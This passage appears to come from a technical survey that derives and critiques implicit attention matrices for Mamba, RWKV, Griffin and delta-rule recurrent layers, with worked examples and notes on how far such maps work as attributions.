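Here $c^{(n)}$ and $b^{(n)}$ contain coordinate $n$ of the readout and input weights for every token, and $L^{(n)}$ is the mask built from that coordinate's decays. Each term is an attention matrix with queries and keys of length 1. A channel with 16 state numbers needs 16 masks, whereas all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one mask.

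In a small regression test on a mixture of two exponential signals, Hu and colleagues found that a state with two decay rates could fit both signals, but a one-dimensional state could not. They also showed that, when run as a recurrence, the model with separate decays needs the same number of operations as one with a shared decay, up to a constant factor. But it lacks the efficient attention form, and it had no specialized software when they wrote.

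If no decay is exactly zero, a single mask is again enough. Let $p_t$ be the product of all decays up to token $t$, taken separately for each coordinate. Dividing the key at token $j$ by $p_j$ and multiplying the query at token $i$ by $p_i$ leaves only the decays between $j$ and $i$, so the mask can again be all ones. (Hu and colleagues swap the labels of queries and keys.) In the earlier Mamba example, the products at token 3 are 0.1 and 0.72. The query $(1,-1)$ becomes $(0.1,-0.72)$, and its product with the unchanged first key $(1,1)$ is −0.62, as before.

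The new key of token 3 is $(0,1/0.72)$, which depends on the decays at tokens 2 and 3. In general, each new key and query depends on the whole text up to that point, so it is no longer a property of its token alone. The keys can also overflow. With a constant decay of 0.5, they double with each token and exceed the range of single-precision arithmetic after 128 tokens.

Allowing this dependence makes the equality much less informative, because saying that a model "is linear attention" then rules out almost nothing. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, proved that every linear recurrence with invertible state updates, even updates that mix coordinates, has an equivalent form without decay if its coefficients may depend on the entire history.

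### When a single mask is enough

Hu and colleagues showed that a scan-only matrix of rank $N$ can be written with one 1-semiseparable mask and queries and keys of length $N$ if and only if it can be divided into blocks along the diagonal that contain all its nonzero entries, with at most $N$ new columns in each block. A column is new if its entries from the diagonal down are not a linear combination of the entries in the same rows of the columns to its left.

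Their example of a failure has four tokens and a state of two numbers. Its matrix has 2s on the diagonal, 1s directly below the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. The matrix is a sum of two masked attentions. But the 1s put all four tokens in one block, and the first three columns are new, one more than the limit of two.

Another of their examples is a layer that copies each token to its own output and adds the first token again to the last output. Two state numbers are enough for this, one to hold the first token and one to pass the current token through. A single mask can let the first token reach the end only if none of its decays is zero. The query-key products then have to produce all the zeros between the other tokens, which requires query and key vectors with nearly as many entries as the text has tokens.

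Both examples require decays of exactly zero, which S6 never reaches. For S6, the absorption argument always gives a single-mask form of the same size. The practical obstacle for Mamba is therefore that its keys depend on history, a dependence that the theorem of Hu and colleagues doesn't restrict.

Rochau requires each coefficient to depend only on the current token, through a function that is the same at every position, and allows each number in the state to have its own mask. Under these conditions, a recurrence computes masked linear attention if its updates all become diagonal in one fixed coordinate system, and every masked linear attention can be computed by such a recurrence. Such a coordinate system exists exactly when each update can be made diagonal on its own and any two updates give the same result in either order.

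Each mask entry is a product of ordinary numbers, so the order of the factors does not affect it. Swapping two tokens that lie strictly between $j$ and $i$ must therefore leave the weight of token $j$ in output $i$ unchanged. If the weight changes, the layer is not masked linear attention of this kind, with any finite number of masks. An unchanged weight does not prove that the layer is masked attention, because the state may change without affecting the readout. The order of updates makes no difference in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, but it generally does in delta-rule models such as DeltaNet.

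In Mamba and Mamba-2, a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so the condition on the coefficients holds only relative to the vectors that enter the recurrence.

### How Mamba-3 changes the mask

In Mamba-2, a token enters the state once. In Mamba-3, it enters partly at its own step and partly at the next one:

$$h_t=a_t\big(h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t\,u_{t-1}\big)+\lambda_t\Delta_t\,u_t,\qquad u_t=B_tx_t .$$

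The layer computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. With $\lambda_t=1$ the formula reduces to Mamba-2. Lahoti and colleagues derived it as a more accurate way to turn a continuous process into discrete steps, and they show that the new mask is Mamba-2's table of decays multiplied by a matrix with two nonzero diagonals. Multiplying this out gives

$$L_{ii}=\lambda_i\Delta_i,\qquad L_{ij}=(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\big(\lambda_j\Delta_j+(1-\lambda_{j+1})\Delta_{j+1}\big)\ \text{ for } i>j .$$

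The strength with which token $j$ reaches all later outputs therefore depends on token $j+1$ as well. With the decays 0.5 and 0.2 from before, all step sizes equal to 1 and all $\lambda_t=0.5$, the mask is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.1&0.2&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The entries below the diagonal are the same as in Mamba-2, but the diagonal entries are half as large. This raises the rank, because rows 2 and 3 of the first two columns are now $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.1,0.2)$, which are not multiples of each other. The mask is 2-semiseparable, so the converse theorem still permits it.

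The new update, together with learned constants added to $B$ and $C$, let Lahoti and colleagues remove the short convolution. The scan-only matrix of Mamba-3 therefore includes some of the mixing between neighbouring tokens that Mamba-2 does outside the recurrence.

Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of state numbers by angles computed from the tokens. These rotations don't have to appear in the mask, because one can apply the accumulated rotation to the queries and keys, as with the absorbed decays. The queries and keys then depend on the whole history again, but they don't grow, because a rotation preserves length. Many Transformers also rotate their queries and keys, but by angles that depend only on position.

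The rotations give intermediate tokens an influence they lack in Mamba-2. For example, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a layer can rotate its state by half a turn at each 1. The weight between two positions then changes sign with every 1 after the earlier position, up to and including the later position. On synthetic arithmetic tasks, Lahoti and colleagues report almost perfect results for Mamba-3, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotations did no better than guessing.

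Another variant of Mamba-3 gives each channel $R$ inputs and $R$ outputs, which amounts to $R^2$ masked attentions with the same mask. But the inputs are copies of a single value, multiplied by scales that are the same for every token. Rochau uses this to show that the weights for each output combine into one number per pair of tokens.

### Softmax attention and whole networks

The title of Dao and Gu's paper, *Transformers are SSMs*, is broader than its theorems. In a footnote, they explain that the connections between transformers and SSMs hold only for certain kinds of attention, and that the title is an homage to an earlier paper on linear attention.

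Hu and colleagues showed why a recurrence with a fixed-size state can't exactly match softmax attention. If the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is $i\times j$, the score matrix has rank 1, since every row is a multiple of $(1,2,3,\dots)$. Taking the exponential of each score gives every square block full rank, and normalization preserves that rank because it only rescales the rows. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the weights of the first 500 tokens in the last 500 outputs form a block of rank 500, so an exact recurrence would need at least 500 numbers in its state, and more for longer texts. A recurrence can still approximate softmax attention, and Dao and Gu list several methods that approximate the exponential with a finite number of features.

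The duality also applies only to a single recurrence with its coefficients fixed at their computed values. It does not cover the rest of the block or how the layer computes those coefficients, so none of these theorems provides a way to convert a trained Mamba network into an equivalent Transformer.

The proofs establish that the matrix of a Mamba-2 head describes one layer's arithmetic exactly, as the matrix of a linear attention head does. They do not establish whether the weights explain anything. The division of the matrix into a mask $L$ and a match between tokens $CB^\top$ is not unique, since absorbing the decays into the queries and keys changes both factors but leaves every output the same. A heat map of either factor alone therefore shows how the model computes its weights, but the layer's mapping from inputs to outputs determines only the product of the two.

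## Extending the matrix to whole blocks and to RWKV, Griffin and delta-rule models

The scan-only matrix leaves out most of the Mamba block, including the short convolution and activation before the recurrence and the gate after it. All three change how much each token contributes to the output. Wolf and colleagues combine them with the recurrence in a single full-block matrix for each channel, then derive similar matrices for Griffin, RWKV and two older designs. They don't cover delta-rule layers such as Gated DeltaNet, but the same unrolling also works for those layers.

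### The convolution, activation and gate

For one channel, the column $x$ holds the channel's value at every token after the block's first projection. The convolution replaces $x_t$ with $f_0x_t+f_1x_{t-1}+\dots$ for a short learned filter $f$. This multiplies $x$ by a banded matrix $M$, with $f_0$ on the diagonal, $f_1$ directly below it, and so on.

The activation is nonlinear, but SiLU$(u)$ is by definition sigmoid$(u)$ times $u$. After a forward pass the values $u=Mx$ are known, so the activation just multiplies each one by a known number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a diagonal matrix $Z$. The scan then multiplies by the scan-only matrix $\alpha$. The output gate multiplies the result at each token $i$ by a number $g_i$, which the block computes by applying SiLU to a projection of that token. The gates form another diagonal matrix, $W'$. Putting the steps together gives

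$$y=W'\,\alpha\,Z\,M\,x=Hx,\qquad H_{ij}=g_i\sum_{l=j}^{i}\alpha_{il}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(u_l)\,f_{l-j}.$$

To see what $M$ does, take the scan-only matrix from the earlier Mamba example and a filter that gives 0.8 to the current token and 0.2 to the one before it. Without the activation and the gate, the product is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1.4&1&0\\-0.62&0.2&-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0&0.2&0.8\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0&0\\1.32&0.8&0\\-0.456&-0.04&-0.8\end{bmatrix}.$$

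In the last row, the scan puts a weight of −1 on position 3. The convolution splits this into −0.8 for token 3 and −0.2 for token 2, because it mixes a little of token 2 into position 3. Token 2 also gets 0.16 from its own position, for a total of −0.04. Its weight was 0.2 in the scan-only matrix, so the convolution changes its sign.

The gate multiplies a whole row by one number. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a gate whose input is −1 multiplies the last row by about −0.27 and turns it into (0.12, 0.01, 0.22). Within one channel, the gate can't change which token has the largest weight in absolute value. It matters when combining channels, because a channel whose gate is near zero contributes almost nothing, however large its scan weights are. In Wolf and colleagues' image tests, leaving out the convolution hurt the maps more than leaving out the gate, and leaving out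 the activation made little difference.

Splitting SiLU$(u)$ into a sigmoid multiplied by the input $u$ preserves its value but not its slope. At $u=-2$, the entry in $Z$ is about 0.12, while the slope of SiLU is about $-0.09$. The matrix $H$ therefore decomposes the output that the block computed for this text, but it can give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change to an input.

The printed formula also omits a term. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the update rules of many recurrent models, and its entry for Mamba adds the current input, multiplied by a learned $d$, to the scan's output. Adding $d$ to every diagonal entry of $\alpha$ restores this term. Without it, the map understates a token's weight in its own output when $d$ is positive and overstates it when $d$ is negative.

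### Normalization in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 normalizes the gated output by dividing a group of channels at each token by their root mean square. The divisor is known after a forward pass, so normalization is one more diagonal matrix, $\mathbb N$, and the full-block matrix becomes

$$H=\mathbb N\,W'\,\alpha\,Z\,M .$$

For a single channel, $\mathbb N$ has one entry per token. Like the gate, it rescales whole rows.

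Wolf and colleagues call the operation GroupRMSNorm, but the statistic in their printed formula subtracts the mean first, which makes it a standard deviation. For a group of two channels with values 3 and 1, the root mean square is about 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1, so the printed formula would make the row more than twice as large as RMS normalization would.

The channels in a Mamba-2 head share a scan-only matrix but not a full-block matrix, because each channel has its own filter, activation values and gate. Including the whole block therefore requires one matrix per channel again, instead of one per head.

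### Griffin, HGRN and RetNet

Griffin's recurrent layer keeps one number per channel and outputs it directly, so it has no readout weights. Its update is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;i_t\,x_t,\qquad a_t=a^{\,c\,r_t},$$

where the input gate $i_t$ and the recurrence gate $r_t$ are sigmoids computed from the current token, $a$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a constant. Unrolling it gives

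$$\alpha_{ij}=\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}a_k\Big)\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;i_j .$$

Griffin also has a convolution before the recurrence and a gate after it. It has no activation between the convolution and the recurrence, so the full-block matrix is $H=W'\alpha M$. The gate uses GeLU, which is similar to SiLU.

The entries of $\alpha$ are never negative, so any negative weight in a Griffin map comes from the convolution or the gate. The square root limits the size of the entries. If every input gate is 1, the squares of the entries in row $i$ add up to $1-\prod_{k=1}^{i}a_k^2$, which is below 1, and smaller input gates reduce this total. The entries themselves can add up to more than 1. With a constant decay of 0.5 and input gates of 1, they are 0.87, 0.43, 0.22 and so on, counting back from the current token, and their sum approaches 1.73.

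HGRN, another gated recurrence, has the weight $(f_{j+1}\cdots f_i)\,i_j$, with a forget gate $f$ in place of Griffin's decay and no square root. RetNet's full-block matrix adds normalization and a gate to the query-key products with their fixed decay. Wolf and colleagues give formulas for both but show no maps of them. They show maps of RecurrentGemma-2B, a Griffin model, for a 32-token prompt, alongside maps of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV model with 430 million. In all three models, links between distant tokens were easier to see in the deeper layers. They tested the faithfulness of explanations built from the maps only for Mamba and RWKV, not for Griffin.

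### RWKV and rows that sum to one

Wolf and colleagues describe the early form of RWKV, which averages past values. With a key $k_j$ for every token, a decay rate $w$ and a learned bonus $u$ for the current token, the weights in each channel are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{-(i-1-j)w+k_j}}{D_i}\ \ (j<i),\qquad \alpha_{ii}=\frac{e^{u+k_i}}{D_i},\qquad D_i=\sum_{m=1}^{i-1}e^{-(i-1-m)w+k_m}+e^{u+k_i}.$$

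The published matrix has several wrong indices. For earlier tokens, its numerator contains $k_t$ where it should have $k_j$, and its denominator repeats a single key instead of summing over all the keys. With these errors, the relative weights of earlier tokens would depend only on distance, not on the tokens themselves. The layer definition printed just above the matrix has the right indices, and the formula here follows from it.

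For example, suppose the weight halves with each token of distance ($w=\ln 2$), $u=0$, and the three keys are 0, $\ln 3$ and 0. The numerators in row 3 are then 0.5, 3 and 1, which add up to 4.5, so the weights are 0.11, 0.67 and 0.22.

Because $D_i$ is the sum of the numerators, every row is positive and sums to one, as in softmax attention. The sigmoid output gate then shrinks the row, so a gate of 0.5 leaves a row sum of 0.5. Mamba's rows have no such constraint. This difference affects *Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025), which subtracts the output of one S6 layer from that of another, a technique borrowed from Transformers. S6 outputs have no fixed scale, so the paper adds a normalization step.

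An RWKV weight can therefore be read as a share, but unlike softmax attention, the layer has no query to match against the keys. For two earlier tokens $j$ and $m$, the ratio of their weights is $e^{(j-m)w+k_j-k_m}$, which doesn't depend on the output position $i$. In the example, token 2 has six times the weight of token 1 in row 3 and in every later row. Later tokens can reduce both weights but can't change their order, whereas a new query in Mamba or a Transformer can.

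The formula matches the recurrence Peng and colleagues list for RWKV-4, in which each row sums to one. RWKV-5 dropped the denominator, so its rows need not sum to one, and moved to a matrix-valued state. RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the token. The checkpoint Wolf and colleagues link to is called "rwkv-2-pile-430m", which suggests a version earlier than RWKV-4, so the formula may not match it exactly.

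Wolf and colleagues also simplify the RWKV layer. Before computing keys, values and gates, RWKV blends each token with the previous one, an operation called token shift. They keep the shift for the keys and gates but ignore it for the values. A banded matrix like $M$ can restore it. If every channel takes 80% from the current token and 20% from the previous one, the last row of the example changes from (0.11, 0.67, 0.22) to (0.22, 0.58, 0.18). The weight of token 1 doubles, so the omission can matter for tokens that come just before an important one.

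### Delta-rule layers

In all the layers so far, a token's stored content fades at a rate that doesn't depend on how similar later tokens are to it. A delta-rule layer can instead overwrite particular content. Its state $S$ works as a table of associations, and multiplying it by a key returns the value stored under that key. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up the old value under the new key and moves it toward the new value by a fraction $\beta_t$. In DeltaNet, the basic version,

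$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t^\top q_t .$$

The keys have length one. With $\beta_t=1$ the old value under $k_t$ disappears completely, while anything stored under perpendicular keys stays as it was.

The state still changes linearly once $\beta_t$ and $k_t$ are fixed, so the recurrence unrolls as before:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top\,(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top)\,q_i .$$

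Each factor between the key and the query removes the part of the stored association that a later token has overwritten. This gives one number for each pair of tokens, shared by all the value channels in a head. Yang, Wang and colleagues derive this matrix but omit the factor $\beta_j$ from its printed entries, though their unrolled state and matrix form both include it.

Suppose token 1 has the key $(1,0)$, token 2 has the key $(0.6,0.8)$, both have $\beta=1$, and the query at token 2 is $(0,1)$. In linear attention, token 1 would have no weight in output 2 because its key is perpendicular to the query. In a delta-rule layer, the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so the update at token 2 subtracts 0.6 times token 1's value along the second key. The query's dot product with that key is 0.8, which gives token 1 a weight of $-0.6\times0.8=-0.48$ and token 2 a weight of 0.8. A token can therefore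 have a large negative weight in a delta-rule map because a later token partly overwrote it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also write the layer as ordinary linear attention over corrected values, $u_t=\beta_t(v_t-v_t^{\text{old}})$, where $v_t^{\text{old}}$ is the value the layer retrieves with the new key. This form is also exact but gives a different map. In the example, token 1 now has a weight of 0 and token 2 a weight of 0.8. But the corrected value of token 2 is $v_2-0.6\,v_1$, so token 2's term includes token 1's contribution of −0.48. A heat map of the query-key products would therefore show content from token 1 as coming from token 2.

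More recent layers add decay to this update. For each of them the weight has the form $\alpha_{ij}=b_j^\top T_{j+1}\cdots T_i\,q_i$, where $b_j$ is the vector under which token $j$ is written and each $T_m$ is the change that token $m$ makes to the existing state:

| Layer | $b_j$ | $T_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | $\beta_jk_j$ | $I-\beta_mk_mk_m^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\beta_jk_j$ | $a_m(I-\beta_mk_mk_m^\top)$ |
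| Kimi Delta Attention | $\beta_jk_j$ | $D_m(I-\beta_mk_mk_m^\top)$ |
| RWKV-7 | $\tilde k_j$ | $\mathrm{diag}(w_m)-\hat\kappa_m(\eta_m\odot\hat\kappa_m)^\top$ |

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added the scalar decay $a_m$ so that the layer could also clear its whole memory quickly. In one retrieval test, models with 1.3 billion parameters had to find a number in 4,000 tokens of text. DeltaNet succeeded 18.6% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes a drawback: the decay shrinks every stored association, including ones the model still needs. The scalar decays factor out of each matrix entry, so a Gated DeltaNet map is a DeltaNet map multiplied entry by entry by Mamba-2's mask.

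Kimi Delta Attention is the recurrent layer of the hybrid model in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *LOCI* (2026), which adapts the layer for video world models, writes the layer's update with a separate decay for each key coordinate. These decays form the diagonal matrix $D_m$, which can't be moved to the front of the matrix product because it doesn't generally commute with the overwriting step.

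RWKV-7 goes further by erasing under one key, $\hat\kappa_m$, and writing under another, $\tilde k_m$, and $\eta_m$ gives each coordinate its own erasure rate. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) writes the layer's output as a sum of token weights of this kind. The decays $w_m$ in RWKV-7 never fall below about 0.55, so a single token can't wipe the whole state by decay alone, as a token with a large step size can in Mamba.

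The rest of the RWKV-7 layer mostly fits the full-block scheme. The layer normalizes the readout, adds a bonus for the current token, and then applies a gate. Normalization subtracts the mean across the head's channels and rescales them. Since those channels share one matrix, the mean can be subtracted from the values instead, without changing the matrix. The bonus adds $r_i\cdot(\rho\odot\tilde k_i)$ to the diagonal after normalization, where $r_i$ is RWKV's name for the query and $\rho$ is a learned vector. The mixing of values across layers is harder to represent. Each layer after the first blends its values with those from the first layer, so some of the content that the matrix moves has skipped the layers in between. Multiplying the maps of successive layers would miss that route.

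*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, in which queries, keys and values each go through their own convolution and SiLU, and the layer normalizes the output of the recurrence. Of these three branches, only the value branch contributes separate factors to the full-block matrix, $H=\mathbb N\,\alpha\,Z\,M$, because $\alpha$ already includes the effect of the query and key convolutions. Gated DeltaNet applies an output gate after the normalization, which adds $W'$ at the front of the product.

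### Untested maps of delta-rule models

No published study appears to have extracted these matrices from a trained delta-rule model and tested them as explanations. Yang, Wang and colleagues only remark that the matrix could interest researchers who study how recurrent networks work. They avoid computing it because their formula requires inverting a matrix, and the computation needed grows with the cube of the text length.

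A map can be computed without the inverse. The computation of row $i$ starts with $p=q_i$, which gives the diagonal weight $\beta_ik_i^\top p$. Then $p$ is replaced with $p-\beta_ik_i(k_i^\top p)$, and the same steps are repeated one token to the left, back to the start of the text. Each step takes operations proportional to the key length, so the work for the whole matrix grows with the square of the text length, as it does for an ordinary attention matrix. The lack of tests therefore isn't due to the maps taking too much computation.

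*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's response back to the words of its prompt. It runs the model once on the full prompt and once with the chosen words masked, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those words. Within a Gated DeltaNet layer, it passes the change back through the values, keys, queries and gates. On Qwen3.5-9B, it outperformed an earlier tracing method in most deletion tests. This is evidence that attribution through Gated DeltaNet can work, but it doesn't validate the implicit matrix, which holds the keys, queries and gates fixed.

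Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, intervened on whole blocks of recurrent layers. They gave models a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, they copied the output of one block of three Gated DeltaNet layers at the last token of a prompt into a second prompt about a different word. The model then gave the answer to the first prompt in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format. The recurrent block had determined what the next softmax attention layer looked up. A map of that softmax layer alone would show which pair the layer read but not where its query came from. Maps of the Gated DeltaNet layers might help trace the query, if they turn out to be faithful.

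### Gates that read the state

An LSTM looks similar at first. It has a cell $c_t$ with a forget gate $f_t$ and an input gate $i_t$:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}).$$

Holding the gates at the values computed in a forward pass and unrolling the first equation gives $\tilde c_j$ a weight of $(f_{j+1}\cdots f_i)\,i_j$ in $c_i$, as in HGRN. But $\tilde c_j$ depends on the previous output $h_{j-1}$, and therefore on every token before $j$, so the weight belongs to a mixture of tokens. One could write the tanh as a known number times its input, as with SiLU, and keep expanding. However, the matrix $U$ mixes all the channels at every step, so the weight between two tokens would become a large matrix that adds up many routes through the earlier outputs.

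The gates cause a second problem because they also read $h_{t-1}$. Changing token 1 in an LSTM can change every later gate, whereas in Mamba it doesn't affect the decay at token 50 within the same layer. Holding the gates fixed therefore ignores much more of what the layer does in an LSTM than it does in Mamba. Yang, Wang and colleagues define a general class of recurrent models whose keys, values, queries and transitions are functions of the current input. They include mLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM with a matrix-valued state, which can be unrolled in the usual way.

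### Omitted parts and storage

Wolf and colleagues' formulas all omit biases. A bias adds a term to the output that does not come from any token, so $Hx$ does not exactly equal the output of a block with biases. In the three-token example, the scan weights in the row for output 2 sum to 2.4, so a convolution bias of 0.1 would add 0.24 to that output if the activation and gate were left out. Anyone who checks a map against the model's real outputs has to add this term back.

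The formulas also leave out the projections at the start and end of the block, which mix channels but not tokens. Each channel's map stays the same without them, but the omission affects how to interpret the maps together, because the final projection may amplify one channel, suppress another, or make two channels with large weights cancel out. Including both projections would require a matrix for every pair of tokens instead of one number per channel.

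Even without the projections, storage is a serious limit. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B as having 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, each with 48 value heads of 128 channels, which gives 2,304 scan-only matrices. For a text of 4,096 tokens, storing them as full squares with two bytes per entry takes about 77 gigabytes. Full-block matrices differ between channels, so they take 128 times as much, or about 9.9 terabytes. Leaving out the zeros above the diagonal halves both figures. Storing only the last token's row takes about 19 megabytes for the scan-only matrices and 2.4 gigabytes for the full-block ones.

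Ordinary attention has the same problem on a smaller scale. Fast attention software discards the attention matrix as it goes, so *Gathered, Not Admitted* had to switch to a slower implementation to record it for one layer. Liang and colleagues avoid storing large matrices by processing the text in chunks of 64 tokens and keeping only running totals, so their memory use grows in proportion to the text length. This would also work for implicit attention if the goal is a score for each token, since one can add each block of the matrix to the total and then discard it.

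## Influence that the matrix does not record

The identity $y=\alpha x$ is exact for every text, but Ali and colleagues write $\alpha$ as a function of the input, so it changes with the text. They also describe entry $(i,j)$ as capturing the influence of $x_j$ on $y_i$, which is right only if the coefficients stay the same when token $j$ changes. In a selective model they don't, because each token helps to set the coefficients. An entry is therefore neither the derivative of an output with respect to a token nor the effect of removing that token.

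A token can affect an output in two ways. On the value path, the layer carries the token's content to the output with weight $\alpha_{ij}$. On the coefficient path, the token changes a decay, an input weight or a readout weight, which can change how much of the other tokens' content reaches the output. The token's matrix entry, $\alpha_{ij}$, records only its influence through the value path.

### A token that acts only through the decay

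Suppose one channel has a single state number, input and readout weights of 1, and inputs $(1,0,0)$. Token 2 sets the decay to 0.1, and token 3 sets it to 1, which leaves the state unchanged. The output at token 3 is $0.1\times1=0.1$, all of it from token 1. Token 2 contributes nothing because its value in this channel is zero.

If we replace token 2 with a neutral token that also has a value of zero but sets the decay to 0.9, the output rises by 0.8 to 0.9, even though token 2's recorded contribution was zero. Deleting token 2 would also remove its decay step, so the output would be 1. A token can have a value of zero in one channel and still set a strong decay there, because the layer computes the step size from all of the token's channels.

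A heat map of the weights is no better than one of the contributions. The last row of the matrix is $(0.1,1,1)$, so token 2 has ten times the weight of token 1. But the neutral token would also have a weight of 1, because the product of decays in column 2 starts at token 3. Replacing token 2 with the neutral token instead changes the weight in column 1, from 0.1 to 0.9. A reader would have to compare the two maps to see this change, and then work out which token caused it.

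A realistic example is a token that resets the state at a document boundary. Its own column may look ordinary, so someone who wants to know why the model ignored the first document won't find the reason in that column.

### The full derivative

Let $\hat x_j$ be the whole vector of token $j$ as it enters the scan, and let $e$ be the vector that picks out the channel in question, so that $x_j=e\cdot\hat x_j$. For $j<i$, differentiating the recurrence gives

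$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\hat x_j}=\underbrace{\alpha_{ij}\,e}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{C_iP_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\bar B_j}{\partial\hat x_j}\,x_j+C_iP_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\bar A_j}{\partial\hat x_j}\,h_{j-1}}_{\text{coefficient path}},\qquad P_{ij}=\bar A_i\cdots\bar A_{j+1}.$$

When $j=i$, the derivative has one more term, $(\partial C_i/\partial\hat x_i)\,h_i$, because the readout $C_i$ is also computed from token $i$. The term with $\bar A_j$ depends on $h_{j-1}$, the state just before token $j$. The first token can't affect the output through the decay because the state before it is empty, but a later token can change the contribution of everything stored so far.

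This derivative treats the vectors entering the scan as independent. In the actual block, the short convolution has already mixed each token with its neighbours, and in deeper layers the vectors also contain information that earlier layers moved from other positions. An early token can therefore also change the decays at much later positions.

The derivative also differs from the effect of replacing a token. With $A=-1$ and a step size of softplus$(s)$, the decay is $1/(1+e^s)$, so token 2 has $s\approx2.2$ and the neutral token has $s\approx-2.2$. The slope of the output at token 2 is $-0.09$ per unit of $s$. Linear extrapolation to the neutral token predicts a rise of 0.4, half the actual rise of 0.8.

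Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) derived a similar split for one step of the recurrence in *MambaLRP*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, and which requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer. They started from Gradient × Input, which scores each input by its value times the derivative, and showed that the coefficient path makes these scores add up to the wrong total.

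The decay example has the same problem. If $s$ is a linear function of token 2 with no bias, and the coefficients at the other tokens are constant, token 2 gets a score of $-0.09\times2.2\approx-0.2$ and token 1 gets 0.1. The scores sum to −0.1, but the output is 0.1. Holding the coefficients fixed makes the scores sum to the output, but gives token 2 a score of zero.

### Tokens in between under softmax attention

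Softmax weights also depend on the input, so a Transformer's attention map isn't a map of derivatives either. But a token between two others affects the weight for that pair only through the row's normalizer. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.01 raises all the other weights in the row by about 1% and leaves their ratios unchanged. In the decay example, by comparison, replacing token 2 changes token 1's weight by a factor of nine.

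The derivative shows the difference more generally. With $s_{ij}$ for the attention score and $W_V$ for the matrix that produces the values, a softmax head has, for $j<i$,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\hat x_j}=\alpha_{ij}\Big(W_V+(v_j-y_i)\,\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial\hat x_j}\Big).$$

Both terms contain $\alpha_{ij}$, so a token with almost no weight has almost no local influence through that head. The decay term of the recurrence doesn't contain $\alpha_{ij}$, so a small entry there doesn't guarantee a small local influence. Replacing a low-weight token in a Transformer can still matter, since the new token could have a high score and receive most of the row's weight.

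The early form of RWKV, whose rate of decay is fixed, is closer to softmax on this point.

### Different matrices with the same output

The equation $y=\alpha x$ doesn't determine $\alpha$. With inputs $(1,0,0)$, the last row can be $(0.1,1,1)$ or $(0.1,-7,40)$ and still give 0.1. Row $i$ has $i$ entries and has to satisfy one equation, so $i-1$ entries are free. For a 1,000-token text, the last row has 999 free entries. A Mamba-2 head applies one scan-only matrix to, say, 64 channels, so each row has to satisfy up to 64 equations, but the last row still has at least 936 free entries.

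If the coefficients stay fixed, the scan-only matrix is the only one that gives the right outputs for every possible set of values. Requiring this is sensible because the layer does apply those weights to whatever values it receives. But the requirement doesn't determine how to treat a nonlinear step, where one number serves as both coefficient and value. Wolf and colleagues themselves point out that first-order approximation can put any mixing layer into the form $Y=\alpha X$.

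SiLU is the simplest case. At $u=-2$, Wolf and colleagues use the sigmoid, 0.12, as the weight. The tangent line, $-0.09\,u-0.42$, gives the same output at this point but adds a constant that does not belong to any token. A third choice is the average slope between $u$ and some reference value. With a reference of 1, this gives $0.32\,u+0.41$. The sigmoid is the average slope between 0 and $u$, so using it means choosing zero as the reference.

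The output gate leaves even more freedom in how to assign credit. Wolf and colleagues treat the gate as the coefficient, so the credit goes to the tokens whose content the scan delivered. It would be equally exact to treat the scan's output as the coefficient. All the credit would then go to token $i$, from which the block computes the gate, and the whole map would be diagonal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues divide the credit equally between the gate and the scan's output, because the ordinary gradient counts their product twice.

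Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, measured how much choices of this kind matter. They studied VMamba, an image classifier with selective recurrences, and explained the difference between its scores for an image and for a reference such as random noise. They divided every product among its factors instead of freezing the coefficients. When two factors change, each gets half of the part that depends on both changes. In the decay example, with the neutral token as the reference, this method would assign the entire change of −0.8 to token 2's decay.

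Several rules for dividing credit among the step size, input weight and value, which are multiplied together, give totals that exactly match the difference in score. Three rules that group two of the factors first gave almost the same map as the symmetric rule, with rank correlations above 0.99. Changing the factors one after another lowered the correlation to between 0.83 and 0.85. The decay used to carry credit back through time mattered more. Taking it from the reference, instead of halfway between reference and image, gave a rank correlation of only 0.54, although the total was still exact. The reference image also mattered, since maps made with a black reference and an average-colour reference correlated at 0.11. A correct total is therefore a useful check for programming errors but weak evidence that a map is right.

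### The dispute over attention as explanation

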